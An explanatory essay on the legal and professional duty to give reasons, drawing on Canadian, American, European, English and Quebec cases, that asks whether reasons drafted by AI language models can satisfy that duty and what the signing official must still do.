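# The duty to give reasons in law, government, medicine and auditing when AI produces the output

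## What a duty to give reasons requires, and of whom

A duty to give reasons is a legal or professional rule that requires whoever makes a decision to state why, in a form that others can challenge or review. Judges and many government officials have this duty, and doctors and auditors have versions of it in their professional rules. In each field, an accountable person has the authority to decide and answers for the result. Even a correct result often counts as incomplete without a justification. AI systems now score cases, recommend outcomes and draft reasons in all four fields, which raises the question of whether their output can satisfy the duty and, if so, what the accountable person still has to do.

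An official must justify a decision to the person it affects and, if that person sues, to a reviewing court. A judge must justify a ruling to the parties, especially the losing one, in terms that a higher court can check against the evidence and the law. A clinician must justify a proposed treatment to the patient so that the patient can give informed consent, and must justify a refusal of insurance cover to the patient who receives the denial letter. An auditor must justify an opinion on a company's accounts to the investors who rely on it, through working papers that reviewers and inspectors can follow.

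### What reasons are for

In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), its leading judgment on how courts review officials' decisions, the Supreme Court of Canada set out the usual purposes of giving reasons. People who receive reasons can see whether the decision-maker considered their arguments. Reasons guard against arbitrary power and the appearance of it. A reviewing court needs them to find out what a decision rested on. Writing them also pushes officials to examine their own thinking, which the judges described with a borrowed phrase, the "discipline of reasons". The judges added that people who get reasons are more likely to feel fairly treated. This is a psychological claim, but they supported it with an earlier ruling and a legal textbook. Even without that claim, giving reasons can still be defended as a form of respect, because it lets people answer a refusal instead of only accepting it or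 protesting.

Another, less obvious purpose is consistency. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. An official who refuses a claim because the applicant can walk 200 metres unaided has, on the face of it, committed to refusing the next applicant who can do the same. The official can treat the next case differently only after finding a relevant difference. Judges use reasons this way openly and deliberately. Sherwin observes that modern judges admit they make law for future cases when they explain their decisions, sometimes by announcing a rule and sometimes by stating a principle from which later outcomes follow.

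These purposes depend on different things. A claimant can challenge a written ground, and a court can test it, whoever drafted it. Drafting reasons disciplines only the person who drafts them. A commitment to treat the next case alike requires a person or office that will remember the reason and hold to it. Much of the disagreement about AI-written reasons comes from this difference.

Reasons also differ from explanations, although people often use the words interchangeably. A reason justifies a decision by facts and rules, for example that the applicant can work and the statute pays only people who cannot. An explanation identifies what caused the decision, such as the official's tiredness or a quota of refusals, and the cause may justify nothing. An official with a bad motive may still write down good grounds, and a complete causal account, such as every number inside a piece of software,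 may leave the applicant with no ground to dispute. The Canadian judges used both ideas in one paragraph, writing that reasons explain how and why a decision was made and also that they justify it. Blurring the two does little harm when a person writes the reasons, since most people assume that the grounds an official writes down are at least roughly the ones that moved the official, but that assumption needs separate support when software produces them.

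### The American rule: an agency stands or falls on the grounds it gave

The best-known American rule on the subject comes from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, was reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. While the Commission was considering its plans, the company's managers bought preferred stock that would have brought them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but it made them give up the shares at roughly what they had paid, reasoning that principles of fairness already established by the courts required this. The U.S. Supreme Court held that those principles did not require the managers to give up the shares, and it sent the case back.

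The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on the statute and its own experience with utility reorganisations. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order, although the same outcome had failed when the Commission gave different reasons. Under what lawyers call the *Chenery* rule, a court reviewing a decision that only the agency may make must judge it solely by the grounds the agency invoked. If those grounds are inadequate, the court may not substitute better ones. The agency must also state its grounds clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at them.

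The rule leaves an agency free to decide again, as the Commission did. It may re-examine the facts and issue a new order on new grounds, but it may not keep the old order and have somebody defend it with reasons that nobody gave at the time. Lawyers call such reasons post hoc rationalisation.

The other leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned car safety. In 1977 the American road safety regulator required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, but in 1981 it dropped the requirement before it took effect. Manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of new cars, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached, so the regulator no longer expected much benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court objected that the regulator had not written a single sentence about requiring airbags, the obvious alternative if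 detachable belts were useless. The parties defending the repeal listed difficulties with airbags, including installation in small cars and public hostility. The judges declined to weigh these difficulties because they "were not the agency's reasons".

Under the *State Farm* test, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. It fails if it:

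- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- offered an explanation that runs against the evidence before it;
- reached a view too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Judges applying this test are strict about an agency's reasoning but lenient about how it is written. They will uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if they can follow the agency's reasoning, and they may not overturn one merely because they would have chosen differently. Bolinder (2026) insists that a court must establish that Congress gave the agency power to act before asking whether the agency explained itself. Good reasons therefore cannot make a decision lawful if it lay outside the decider's authority, which matters when someone questions whether the authorised person decided at all.

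The *Chenery* rule does not bind everyone who exercises public power. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a Yale Law Journal article, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it. Juries owe even less explanation, since in an ordinary American or English criminal trial they announce only guilty or not guilty, and nobody may demand their reasoning. So the law sometimes accepts an authoritative decision without reasons, though jurors have heard the evidence in open court and are there to exercise their own judgment.

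### Canada: the decision must be justified, and justifiable is not enough

Canadian officials do not always owe written reasons either. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, fairness tends to require them where the people affected have a right to take part in the process, where a refusal would seriously affect someone, or where there is a right of appeal. When reasons are required, the decision-maker must use them to justify the decision to the people it affects, and a defensible outcome is not enough without that justification.

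*Vavilov* also gives the fullest account of how a court should read reasons. Judges start with the written reasons and do not expect perfection. They read them together with the record, meaning the material that the decision-maker had and considered. The record may explain an apparent gap by showing that the parties had conceded the point or that the official had followed a published policy. Judges may also supply a missing step if the reasons clearly point to it. But an agency cannot give someone inadequate reasons and then defend the decision from internal files which that person never saw. Reasons that only repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and state a conclusion are of little help. The challenger bears the burden of proof and cannot win by showing only a minor error.

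The Federal Court of Appeal applied all this strictly in May 2026, in *Canadian Nuclear Laboratories v. Canada*. The environment minister had issued a permit for a radioactive waste facility at Chalk River, Ontario, in the habitat of one protected turtle species and two protected bat species. The statute allowed this only if the minister believed that the applicant had considered all reasonable alternatives and adopted the best solution. Kebaowek First Nation and several environmental groups challenged the permit. The Federal Court had ruled for them in *Kebaowek First Nation v. Attorney General of Canada* (2025), largely because it disagreed with how the minister had applied the statute.

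The appeal judges reached the same result by different reasoning. As the law firm McCarthy Tétrault recounts in *Back to 'Reasons First'* (2026), the minister had given no formal reasons and did not have to. The judges therefore searched the permit, the decision letter and the internal memorandum for reasoning, but found no sign of how the minister had understood the statutory words. They would not rely on a civil servant's later affidavit on the point, because an agency that supplies new reasons to the reviewing court is "bootstrapping", or trying to justify its decision after the fact. They also criticised the lower court for working out what "reasonable alternatives" meant, which was the minister's task. The judges sent the matter back to the minister although, as Persaud stresses in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, they thought the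 site might well be defensible.

The principle also applies to small cases. *Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister's counsel can't replace visa officer's* (Carolino, 2026) describes a case in which a visa officer refused a study permit to a woman from Nepal. Government lawyers tried to fill the obvious gaps in the officer's reasoning, but the court did not let them.

### Europe and England

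Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2012) gives every person a right to good administration. That right includes a hearing before any adverse individual measure, access to one's own file, and "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". The article covers the Union's own institutions and agencies, so a benefits office in Lyon mainly follows French law on giving reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union extends the duty to the Union's legal acts in general, including legislation, whereas an act of Congress need not state its reasons.

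English law has no general duty to give reasons, but it has many specific ones. In the leading case, *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a council had approved a development in the Kent Downs, a protected landscape, against the advice of its own professional advisers. Environmental regulations required the council to state its main reasons, and Daly (2017) notes in *Case Comment* that it conceded it had not done so. Lord Carnwath, who gave the UK Supreme Court's judgment, also considered the common law, which judges make case by case. *Giving reasons for planning decisions*, in Local Government Lawyer, explains that the common law imposes no general duty, but that the circumstances of a decision can create one. The Court of Appeal had found such circumstances earlier that year in *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council and Another*, another planning dispute, where it thought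 the need for transparency particularly strong. Lord Carnwath found it "hard to detect a coherent approach" in the duties that Parliament has enacted (quoted by Dobson in the *Law Gazette*).

The law is clearer about what adequate reasons require than about who must give them. Where reasons are required, they must leave no genuine doubt about what the authority decided and why. HSF Kramer's *Public bodies reasoning must leave no room for genuine doubt* (2018) adds that a court must quash a planning permission if the defect in the reasons goes to the heart of the justification for it.

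### Scores, drafted reasons and a ninety-second signature

Large agencies have little time to write adequate reasons. In one tax case, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal acknowledged that the revenue agency serves millions of taxpayers with limited resources, but still found its reasons below standard, especially since six-figure sums were at stake. An agency in that position would understandably want software to help.

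Some of the software are scoring systems, which take in data about a case and produce a number, a class or a prediction, such as the probability that a defendant will reoffend or a flag on a suspicious invoice. These systems don't produce an argument, so an accountable person who relies on a score still has to find reasons and write them down. If that person cannot, anyone can see that the reasons are missing.

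A language model is an AI system that generates text, and an official can ask it for a recommendation and a justification in a single request. The draft it produces has findings of fact, a legal test and a conclusion, all in the right order. A judge who reads the draft finds the written grounds that judges must look for under *Chenery* and *Vavilov*, but cannot tell from the page whether anybody weighed the case. The grounds may also have nothing to do with what led the model to recommend one outcome over another.

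Suppose an official refuses a claim for disability benefit. A language model wrote the reasons, which cite the medical report, apply the statutory test and answer the claimant's main argument. The official opened the draft, changed nothing, and signed it after ninety seconds. The signature is the sign-off, by which an accountable person approves an output under their own name.

*Federal Court quashes 'stream of consciousness' CERB decision* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar real case. In May 2026, Canada's Federal Court set aside a finding that someone was ineligible for a pandemic benefit, because the decision-maker's reasons were "hardly" intelligible. The fictional letter would not fail that way, because language models produce orderly prose easily. The claimant's lawyer would have to look instead for a factual error, an argument that the letter passed over, or evidence about the ninety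 seconds.

If the lawyer finds a serious gap, the official cannot save the refusal with reasons worked out after the challenge arrives, and the agency can only take the claim back and decide it again. If there is no gap, the claimant has a coherent letter that fits the record and carries the right signature, but people disagree about whether the official has given reasons at all.

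## The view that reasons must be the decision-maker's own

On the personal-reasons view, reasons count only if the accountable person worked them out. An official who signs an AI-drafted refusal letter after ninety seconds has therefore not given reasons, because nobody with authority over the claim formed the grounds in the letter. Signing a text written by another person or a machine does not make its reasons the signer's own, however good the text is.

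People who hold this view give four arguments: a person with authority to decide may not delegate it; giving a reason is a commitment, which a machine cannot make; decision-makers can discover that a conclusion fails by writing out their reasons for it; and the state owes the person affected a judgment made by another person. A Quebec judge drew on several of these arguments in April 2026, when ruling on an award that an arbitrator had apparently left to a language model.

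### An award that rested on invented cases

The Superior Court of Québec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) arose from a private arbitration. The Osman centre, which houses adults in need of care for a Montreal health authority, claimed about $1.2 million for a period when it had places available but no residents. The authority refused for the last time in November 2021. An agreement between the health ministry and the association representing such homes allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement, but the association did not send one until August 2024. The arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

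The centre and the association asked the court to annul the award. Quebec judges have little power to do this, since they may not review the merits of an arbitrator's decision and an error of law is not enough. Justice Martin Sheehan therefore rejected the argument that the 90-day limit broke Quebec's rules on limitation periods. He added that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a comparable notice clause in a construction case. The arbitrator's result may well have been correct, but Sheehan annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had arrived at the reasons.

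The arbitrator's legal analysis cited five authorities that did not exist. One was an article that nobody could find, and three were court judgments whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The fifth was an arbitration award that supposedly accepted a contractual 30-day limit, but the real decision with a similar reference applied a 30-day limit from the Labour Code. The arbitrator's other citations appeared only in summaries of the parties' arguments, so only the invented sources supported the arbitrator's own reasoning. Sheehan thought a party could reasonably believe that checking these sources would have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

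The health authority objected that no expert had proved any use of AI. Sheehan answered that a civil case requires only proof on a balance of probabilities. The invented sources were enough to show that the arbitrator had delegated the authority to decide and then failed to review the result. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The ruling still allows an arbitrator to use researchers, clerks, translators and lawyers' notes, and to consult colleagues, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the writing and nobody else takes control of it. A false citation does not always invalidate an award. Judges must weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award, so they might excuse minimal use of AI or an error on a minor issue.

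Lawyers already disagree about how much the ruling forbids. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reads it as a ban on delegating the writing of reasons to anyone, including tribunal staff. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* stresses that the use of AI was not itself the ground for annulment. In Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, Paul Daly, who favours using AI to improve officials' reasons, treats who made the decision as the central question.

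Daly adds that invented sources or other signs of AI use may justify a court in lifting the secrecy that normally covers deliberations, a point Sheehan did not state. The decision-maker would then have to explain how they used the model and hand over their prompts, so that the court could find out whether they had decided the case at all.

### Authority that a person may not pass on

The non-delegation rule prevents a person with the power to decide from handing the decision to someone or something else. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's knowledge and experience, and Sheehan thought they could obviously expect that person to decide. A statute that gives a decision to a minister creates the same expectation. In Canadian administrative law, according to Torkin Manes' *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, the rule does not cover purely administrative tasks, and a statute may allow a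 decision-maker to delegate further if standards guide whoever receives the power.

This argument holds even if AI text contains no errors. If a minister's brother-in-law decided every case correctly, the decisions would still be unlawful, because Parliament gave the power to the minister. But Parliament could change the law to reassign the power, so the argument does not show that a human must always decide.

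It also leaves a gap, because the rule forbids delegating the decision but does not directly cover drafting. The Quebec arbitrator may have decided the case at the hearing and then asked a model to write the reasons. Invented citations prove that nobody checked the draft, but they don't prove that the arbitrator delegated the decision. Sheehan could infer delegation only by treating the writing of reasons as part of making the decision.

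### Writing as a test of the conclusion

Sheehan supported that step with judges' experience. The Quebec Court of Appeal had remarked in an earlier arbitration case that anyone who has to judge knows how often trying to justify a first impression shows it to be wrong. The Supreme Court of Canada had similarly accepted in *Baker* (1999) that the process of writing reasons may itself produce a better decision.

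Suppose an official starts to write that a claimant can work, checks the medical report for support, and finds that it describes only the claimant's good days. The official may then change the decision. Someone who reads a model's finished draft is less likely to be stopped by this problem, because the justification is already written.

If the AI's conclusions were always right, this argument would fail, because there would be no mistakes to discover. But most of it would still hold if the AI merely stopped hallucinating. A letter can cite real cases and true facts and still defend the wrong result, and a language model can write equally orderly cases for granting and refusing the same claim. The argument does rely on judges' experience, which is weak evidence for a claim about how people think. A decision-maker might also get much of the same benefit by writing private notes before opening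 the draft.

### A reason commits whoever gives it

An official who gives a reason takes on a commitment about later cases, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. A model makes no such commitment, so if it refuses one claimant for being able to walk 200 metres and approves the next who can do the same, nobody can accuse it of breaking one. Sheehan quoted the legal scholar Richard Re, who wrote that part of the issue is "whether the deciding court itself has adduced an acceptable justification". A justification that a commentator could supply would not be enough, because the commentator is not responsible for the ruling.

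Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, an essay for the law blog Balkinization, that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend their reasoning, and that the software can make this harder. The essay's example is the Dutch tax authority, which spent most of the 2010s looking for fraud in childcare benefit claims with the help of a self-learning scoring system. Families with certain characteristics, such as dual nationality, received higher risk scores, and the authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Civil servants checked the flagged claims, but they got no explanation of the scores and so could not have defended the reasoning behind them.

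Even perfect drafting would not make a machine answerable, so a person or institution must still commit to the reasons. But this does not show that the person must have written them. A tenant who signs a standard lease owes the rent even though someone else wrote the lease, and an official might take on a drafted reason in the same way. The argument is much stronger against signing without reading, because an official who does not know what ground the letter gave cannot apply that ground to the next claimant.

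### The judgment of another person

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, an essay on the Australian Public Law blog, Pasquale (2025) calls thinking a duty that officials may not delegate. Pasquale argues that a legal opinion should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with a case. A model has no experience that would help it understand what a refusal does to someone's life, so when it expresses understanding, it is only predicting the words that a person who understood would use.

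Pasquale finds legal support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that a minister must "apply his own mind to the issues raised by these documents". Justice Kiefel added that the minister must appreciate who is making the arguments, and that a minister with only a summary would be considering "someone else's view of them". The case did not involve AI, and the judges' objection did not depend on whether the summary was accurate.

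The argument has a precursor in Plato. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens a discussion of AI judges with Plato's comparison of two doctors, one of whom persuades the patient to cooperate before completing the cure. Plato's speakers agree that this doctor is far better. But the passage mainly supports explaining and persuading, which a language model can also do, and showing that a human must do them requires further argument.

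This argument depends least of the four on machines making mistakes, because a claimant who wants a person to hear them has the same complaint however good the machine is. It is also the hardest to prove to someone who doesn't share it, and a claimant waiting months for money might prefer a quick, correct answer from software. Pasquale accepts some trade-offs, such as letting software ticket a driver whom a camera filmed passing a red light, or process a fishing licence, provided that people can appeal to a human reasonably soon. In another Australian case, the submissions ran past 700 pages. A minister doesn't have to read every page of submissions that long, but must personally consider the potentially decisive arguments.

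### What Quebec's judges may do with AI

Four months after the arbitration ruling, Quebec's judges adopted a version of the personal-reasons view for themselves. The Superior Court of Québec issued its *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, dated 31 August 2026, jointly with the Court of Appeal, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts. In the Superior Court's accompanying press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four chief judges said that generative AI cannot do the work of judging "even in part". The guidelines followed a March report in La Presse that a Quebec judge's decision had cited cases that did not exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026).

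The guidelines are recommendations. They advise judges not to use generative AI to assess evidence or credibility, determine an outcome, or draft any part of the analysis that justifies a decision. A judge may use it, under strict conditions, to:

- correct or translate the judge's own texts, except draft judgments;
- build a chronology from facts that the judge has already identified;
- summarise testimony or a document without interpreting it;
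- find information in a specific document.

The judge must check the output against the source. An optional checklist also covers whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This addresses the worry that a ready draft replaces thinking.

The permission to summarise is hard to reconcile with *Tickner*. Under the guidelines, a tool may report what a witness said, but only the judge may select what is relevant or credible. Any short summary of a long hearing leaves things out, so a tool that writes one has to choose what to omit. Checking the summary against the recording reduces the problem but uses up much of the time saved.

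The ban on drafting is also less settled than the chief judges' language suggests. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) reported that the court would let some 20 judges use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for deciding cases. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 judges volunteered and the trial ran until March 2026. The August guidelines are cautious partly because the courts have no approved, secure tool, and the courts expect to revise them if they get one.

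### The objection from law clerks

Judges already sign opinions drafted by law clerks, who are often recent graduates and sometimes write the whole opinion. *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* gives a reason this seems acceptable in courts, even if scholarship has different norms. A judicial opinion is an institution's message, and its importance comes from the formalities, so individual authorship matters little. If that is right, it is hard to see why a judge may sign a clerk's draft but not a model's.

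Pasquale has two replies. The first is that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has lived in, while a model only predicts the next piece of text. This is the weaker reply, because how a model produces text does not settle how good the reasoning in the text is. The reply works only if the state owes people the judgment of someone with human experience.

The second reply is that the comparison doesn't matter, because the decision-maker must engage with the case whoever helps. *Tickner* condemned reliance on a human summary, and Sheehan allowed clerks only if the decision-maker keeps control of the reasons. This is a better answer, but anyone who gives it must also condemn a judge who signs a clerk's opinion unread just as firmly as one who signs a model's. Signing unread work may be common in busy courts and ministries, and Pasquale accepts that rubber-stamping is older than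 automation.

### The benefit refusal

On the personal-reasons view, the disability benefit refusal was wrong even if the letter contains no mistake. The official had the power to decide, and ninety seconds is too short to weigh a medical report and the claimant's arguments. The agency should have an official read the evidence, work out the grounds and decide the claim again, even if the likely result is another refusal.

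Pasquale describes a real plan close to this example. Nevada's employment department intended to use a Google AI service in unemployment benefit disputes. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agreed would sign, while one who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing would therefore be much less trouble. Experts warned that a court might be unable to overturn a mistaken ruling because it is not allowed to substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

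The claimant's main difficulty is proof. Invented cases exposed the Quebec arbitrator, but the benefit letter contains none. Without a computer log showing the ninety seconds, or an order to produce the prompts, the letter looks like any other careful refusal. Pasquale concedes that it is hard to tell afterwards whether someone considered a case, and cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", which would cost money and require a workable definition of rubber-stamping. Even with the log, the Quebec ruling would not guarantee success, because a public benefit decision would go to judicial review, and Sheehan left open whether a court conducting such a review might uphold a reasonable decision despite the breach.

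The case is harder if the official read the whole file and decided to refuse before asking the model for a letter. As Blake reads the Quebec ruling, the official has still delegated the writing of reasons, which nobody may do. As Daly reads it, the official made the decision and only had help expressing it.

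## The view that reasons are judged by their text

On the adequate-text view, reasons count if the text answers the case and fits the record, whoever drafted it. An official who sends a refusal letter drafted by a language model has given reasons as long as the letter states real grounds, deals with the claimant's main arguments and describes the evidence accurately. People who hold this view can still object to officials who stop thinking, and can say that the non-delegation rule deals separately with an official who never decided anything.

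Much of the law already judges reasons by their text. Reviewing judges rarely learn what the decision-maker was actually thinking, and the person who signs the reasons often didn't write them. Clerks write drafts for judges, civil servants draft ministers' letters, and lawyers sometimes draft findings for a judge who has just ruled in their client's favour.

The view also has a practical advantage for the person who lost. According to Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI*, proving in Canada that a tribunal handed its authority to a machine requires a complex inquiry into how the tribunal used the tool and what data went into it. A claimant doesn't need that information to show that a decision letter ignores half of a medical report. Samaha, whom Pasquale cites, goes further and defends some rubber-stamping as a way for overworked officials to reach good decisions with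 a tolerable amount of effort.

### A judgment copied from the winning side

The leading Canadian case on borrowed reasons is the Supreme Court's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth in May 2001, when his mother's uterus ruptured and cut off his oxygen. Staff had 10 to 15 minutes to deliver him safely but took 23. After a 30-day trial, Justice Groves found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital negligent and awarded about $4 million.

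The judgment had 368 paragraphs. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that the judge, Groves, took 321 of them almost word for word from the family's closing submissions without saying so, wrote 40 in his own words, and mixed the two in seven. Two of the three judges in the British Columbia Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. They thought the form of the reasons was itself strong evidence that Groves had not examined the case independently.

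The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice McLachlin treated the copying as a complaint about fair process, separate from whether the decision was correct. The law presumes that judges are impartial and do their sworn duty. A challenger can rebut that presumption only with cogent evidence that would lead a reasonable person, knowing all the circumstances, to conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. Copying alone doesn't prove this, even without attribution. Mondaq's *Please Don't Copy This Reasoning* explains that a court should consider how complex the case was, what and how much the judge copied, and what part the copied passages play in the reasons as a whole.

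McLachlin defended copying partly by arguing that judges are busy. She also quoted the scholar Simon Stern, who argued that legal prose is formulaic partly because of a commitment to treating similar cases alike. *Does the Writing in Reasons for Judgment Have to be Original?* (2013) reproduces the passage, which contrasts judgments with novels and term papers, where readers expect original work.

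Groves's judgment survived the complaint about copying because it contained signs of independent thought. Groves had rejected some of the family's key submissions, made findings against them, and changed the damages they asked for. The Mondaq article is less favourable, noting that the paragraphs in Groves's own words mostly set out uncontroversial facts.

The Supreme Court then checked the reasons against the evidence and found serious errors. For example, Groves had blamed the nurse for reacting too slowly to signs of the rupture, but the evidence showed that a faster reaction could not have got the baby out in time. The judges dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants and left only one obstetrician liable, for not properly explaining the risk of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. This is good evidence for the adequate-text view, because the appeal judges could find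 the mistakes regardless of who had written the paragraphs. But it took two levels of appeal, which few people refused a benefit could afford.

*Cojocaru* adopts the view only in part. McLachlin was concerned that extensive copying may show that the reasons "do not reflect the judge's thinking", so she treated the text as evidence of what the judge thought. She also thought that writing in their own words helps judges work through the issues, and called it the best practice in complex cases, though not doing so is not enough to overturn a decision. In *University of Alberta v. Chang* (2012), which ABlawg contrasts with *Cojocaru*, Alberta's Court of Appeal sent cut-and-paste judgments back for a new hearing.

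The case is an imperfect precedent for AI drafting for two reasons. The presumption protected a sworn judge, and a court might not extend it as generously to a benefits official. The copied paragraphs also came from submissions that the defendants had been able to answer, whereas a claimant never sees a model's draft before the official signs it. The two kinds of copying may overlap in practice. Administrative Law Matters raises the possibility that a decision-maker copies a party's submissions, as *Cojocaru* allows, and those submissions contain a model's hallucinations.

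### When the winner's lawyer writes the findings

American judges have disputed a similar practice for decades. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman had sued a city that refused to make her its recreation director. The trial judge ruled in a short memorandum that the city had turned her down because of her sex, then asked the woman's lawyer to write detailed findings. The appeal court thought this justified especially close scrutiny of the findings. The Supreme Court disagreed. It had itself criticised judges for adopting the winner's findings word for word, and it recognised that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it held that even findings adopted verbatim "are those of the court" and can be reversed on appeal only if clearly erroneous.

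The trial judge in *Anderson* set out the essential findings in a memorandum, gave the city a chance to object at length, and issued a final version that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of such rulings, includes a contrasting case from Maine, *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), in which the judge asked the winning lawyer for findings without indicating the reasoning behind the decision. Maine's highest court sent the case back because the evidence was too extensive and complex for the lawyer to have guessed that reasoning. An official who tells a model to refuse a claim on a particular ground resembles the judge in *Anderson*, while one who types "write a refusal" and leaves the model to find a ground resembles the judge in *Clifford*.

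Federal appeal courts have also limited how far judges may copy a party's text. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), the judges accepted that a trial court may adopt a party's proposed findings of fact, but refused to condone a trial court's copying of a party's whole proposed opinion. They described opinions as proof to the litigants that a judge had wrestled with their arguments. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1996) noted that several appeal courts consider a judge's lack of personal attention when reviewing adopted findings, and that its own approach was even more critical.

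In some of these rulings, the judges objected to the text itself. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), they complained that adopting an entire brief conceals which arguments persuaded the court and why it rejected the others. In *Andre v. Bendix Corp.* (1985), a trial judge had adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, including spelling mistakes and references to numbered "Facts" that appeared nowhere in the decision. The winning side listed 94 places where the judge had edited the brief, so the appeal judges were sure that the judge had read it. They still found the decision defective, mainly because the findings were inadequate. A supporter of the adequate-text view would treat an AI draft in almost exactly the same way.

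### Using a model to write better reasons

Paul Daly is more optimistic. He thinks a language model could help a tribunal produce reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than a human decision-maker could produce alone. This is plausible for the pandemic benefit decision that a Canadian judge found hardly intelligible, since a model could have turned the official's notes into readable grounds. In the abstract reproduced in Administrative Law Matters' *New Paper*, Daly has reservations about using AI in daily government work but thinks tribunals may be unusually good places to experiment. He also warned that a lazy decision-maker might let the model decide. Perry (2025), a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, is more cautious and treats providing reasons as a high-risk use of generative AI.

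*Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Pesch 2025), an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, sets out when AI-written reasons would satisfy the duty in European law. Suppose a model reads an application for a building permit and drafts a refusal because the building would be too close to the property line. If the authority sends the letter without meaningful human involvement, it has not given reasons, because the text does not show which factors produced the decision. If an official checks the draft properly and agrees with it, the reasons become the official's own, even without changes. Nobody then needs to know how the model works, because a reader can check the distance and the rule directly.

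Pesch's argument about checking supports the adequate-text view, but whether a letter satisfies the duty depends on what the official did. The same letter satisfies the duty in one case and breaches it in the other, and Pesch concedes that the cases will be hard to tell apart in practice.

One tribunal judge has tried to remove that doubt by disclosing his use of AI. *VP Evans (as executrix of HB Evans, deceased) & Ors v HMRC* (2025), in the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), concerned eleven appeals over capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted documents from the UK tax authority, HMRC. Judge Christopher McNall granted part of the request, then explained that AI had helped to produce the decision. He had used a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, available to judges, mainly to summarise the documents before him. He checked the summaries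 and did no legal research with the tool.

Judge McNall thought the application suited AI because it was a narrow procedural matter, decided on paper, with no witnesses whose honesty was in doubt. Official guidance also encouraged tribunals to use tools that speed up decisions. McNall relied on *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, a higher tribunal's ruling that a judge's independent judgment must be clear "from a fair reading of the decision", and added that the work of weighing the arguments and framing the order had been "entirely mine".

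Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* reported this as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind. The headline suggests more than McNall described, since summarising the parties' documents is not the same as drafting the reasons for a ruling. *VP Evans* therefore gives only modest support to AI-written reasons. McNall also did not leave readers to judge the decision by its text alone. He noted that judges don't generally have to describe their preparatory work, but thought it right to do so here.

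### Whether AI faces a stricter standard than people

Groves copied most of a judgment and was still given the benefit of the doubt, so supporters of AI drafting can reasonably ask why a model's text should face more suspicion. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues made a general version of this complaint in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), arguing that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People ask a judge for the grounds of a decision, not for an account of the brain activity behind it, and Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of automated decisions should usually take the same form.

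Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that some situations, such as automated transport, justify demanding more transparency from algorithms. After a crash, an engineer trying to prevent another needs to know how the software works, and a plausible statement of its aims would be little help.

For a single refusal letter, Zerilli and colleagues have the better case, because the claimant needs a ground to dispute. The stricter standard makes more sense for the agency, because one model may draft letters for a whole country and repeat the same mistake in all of them, affecting more claimants than one careless official could.

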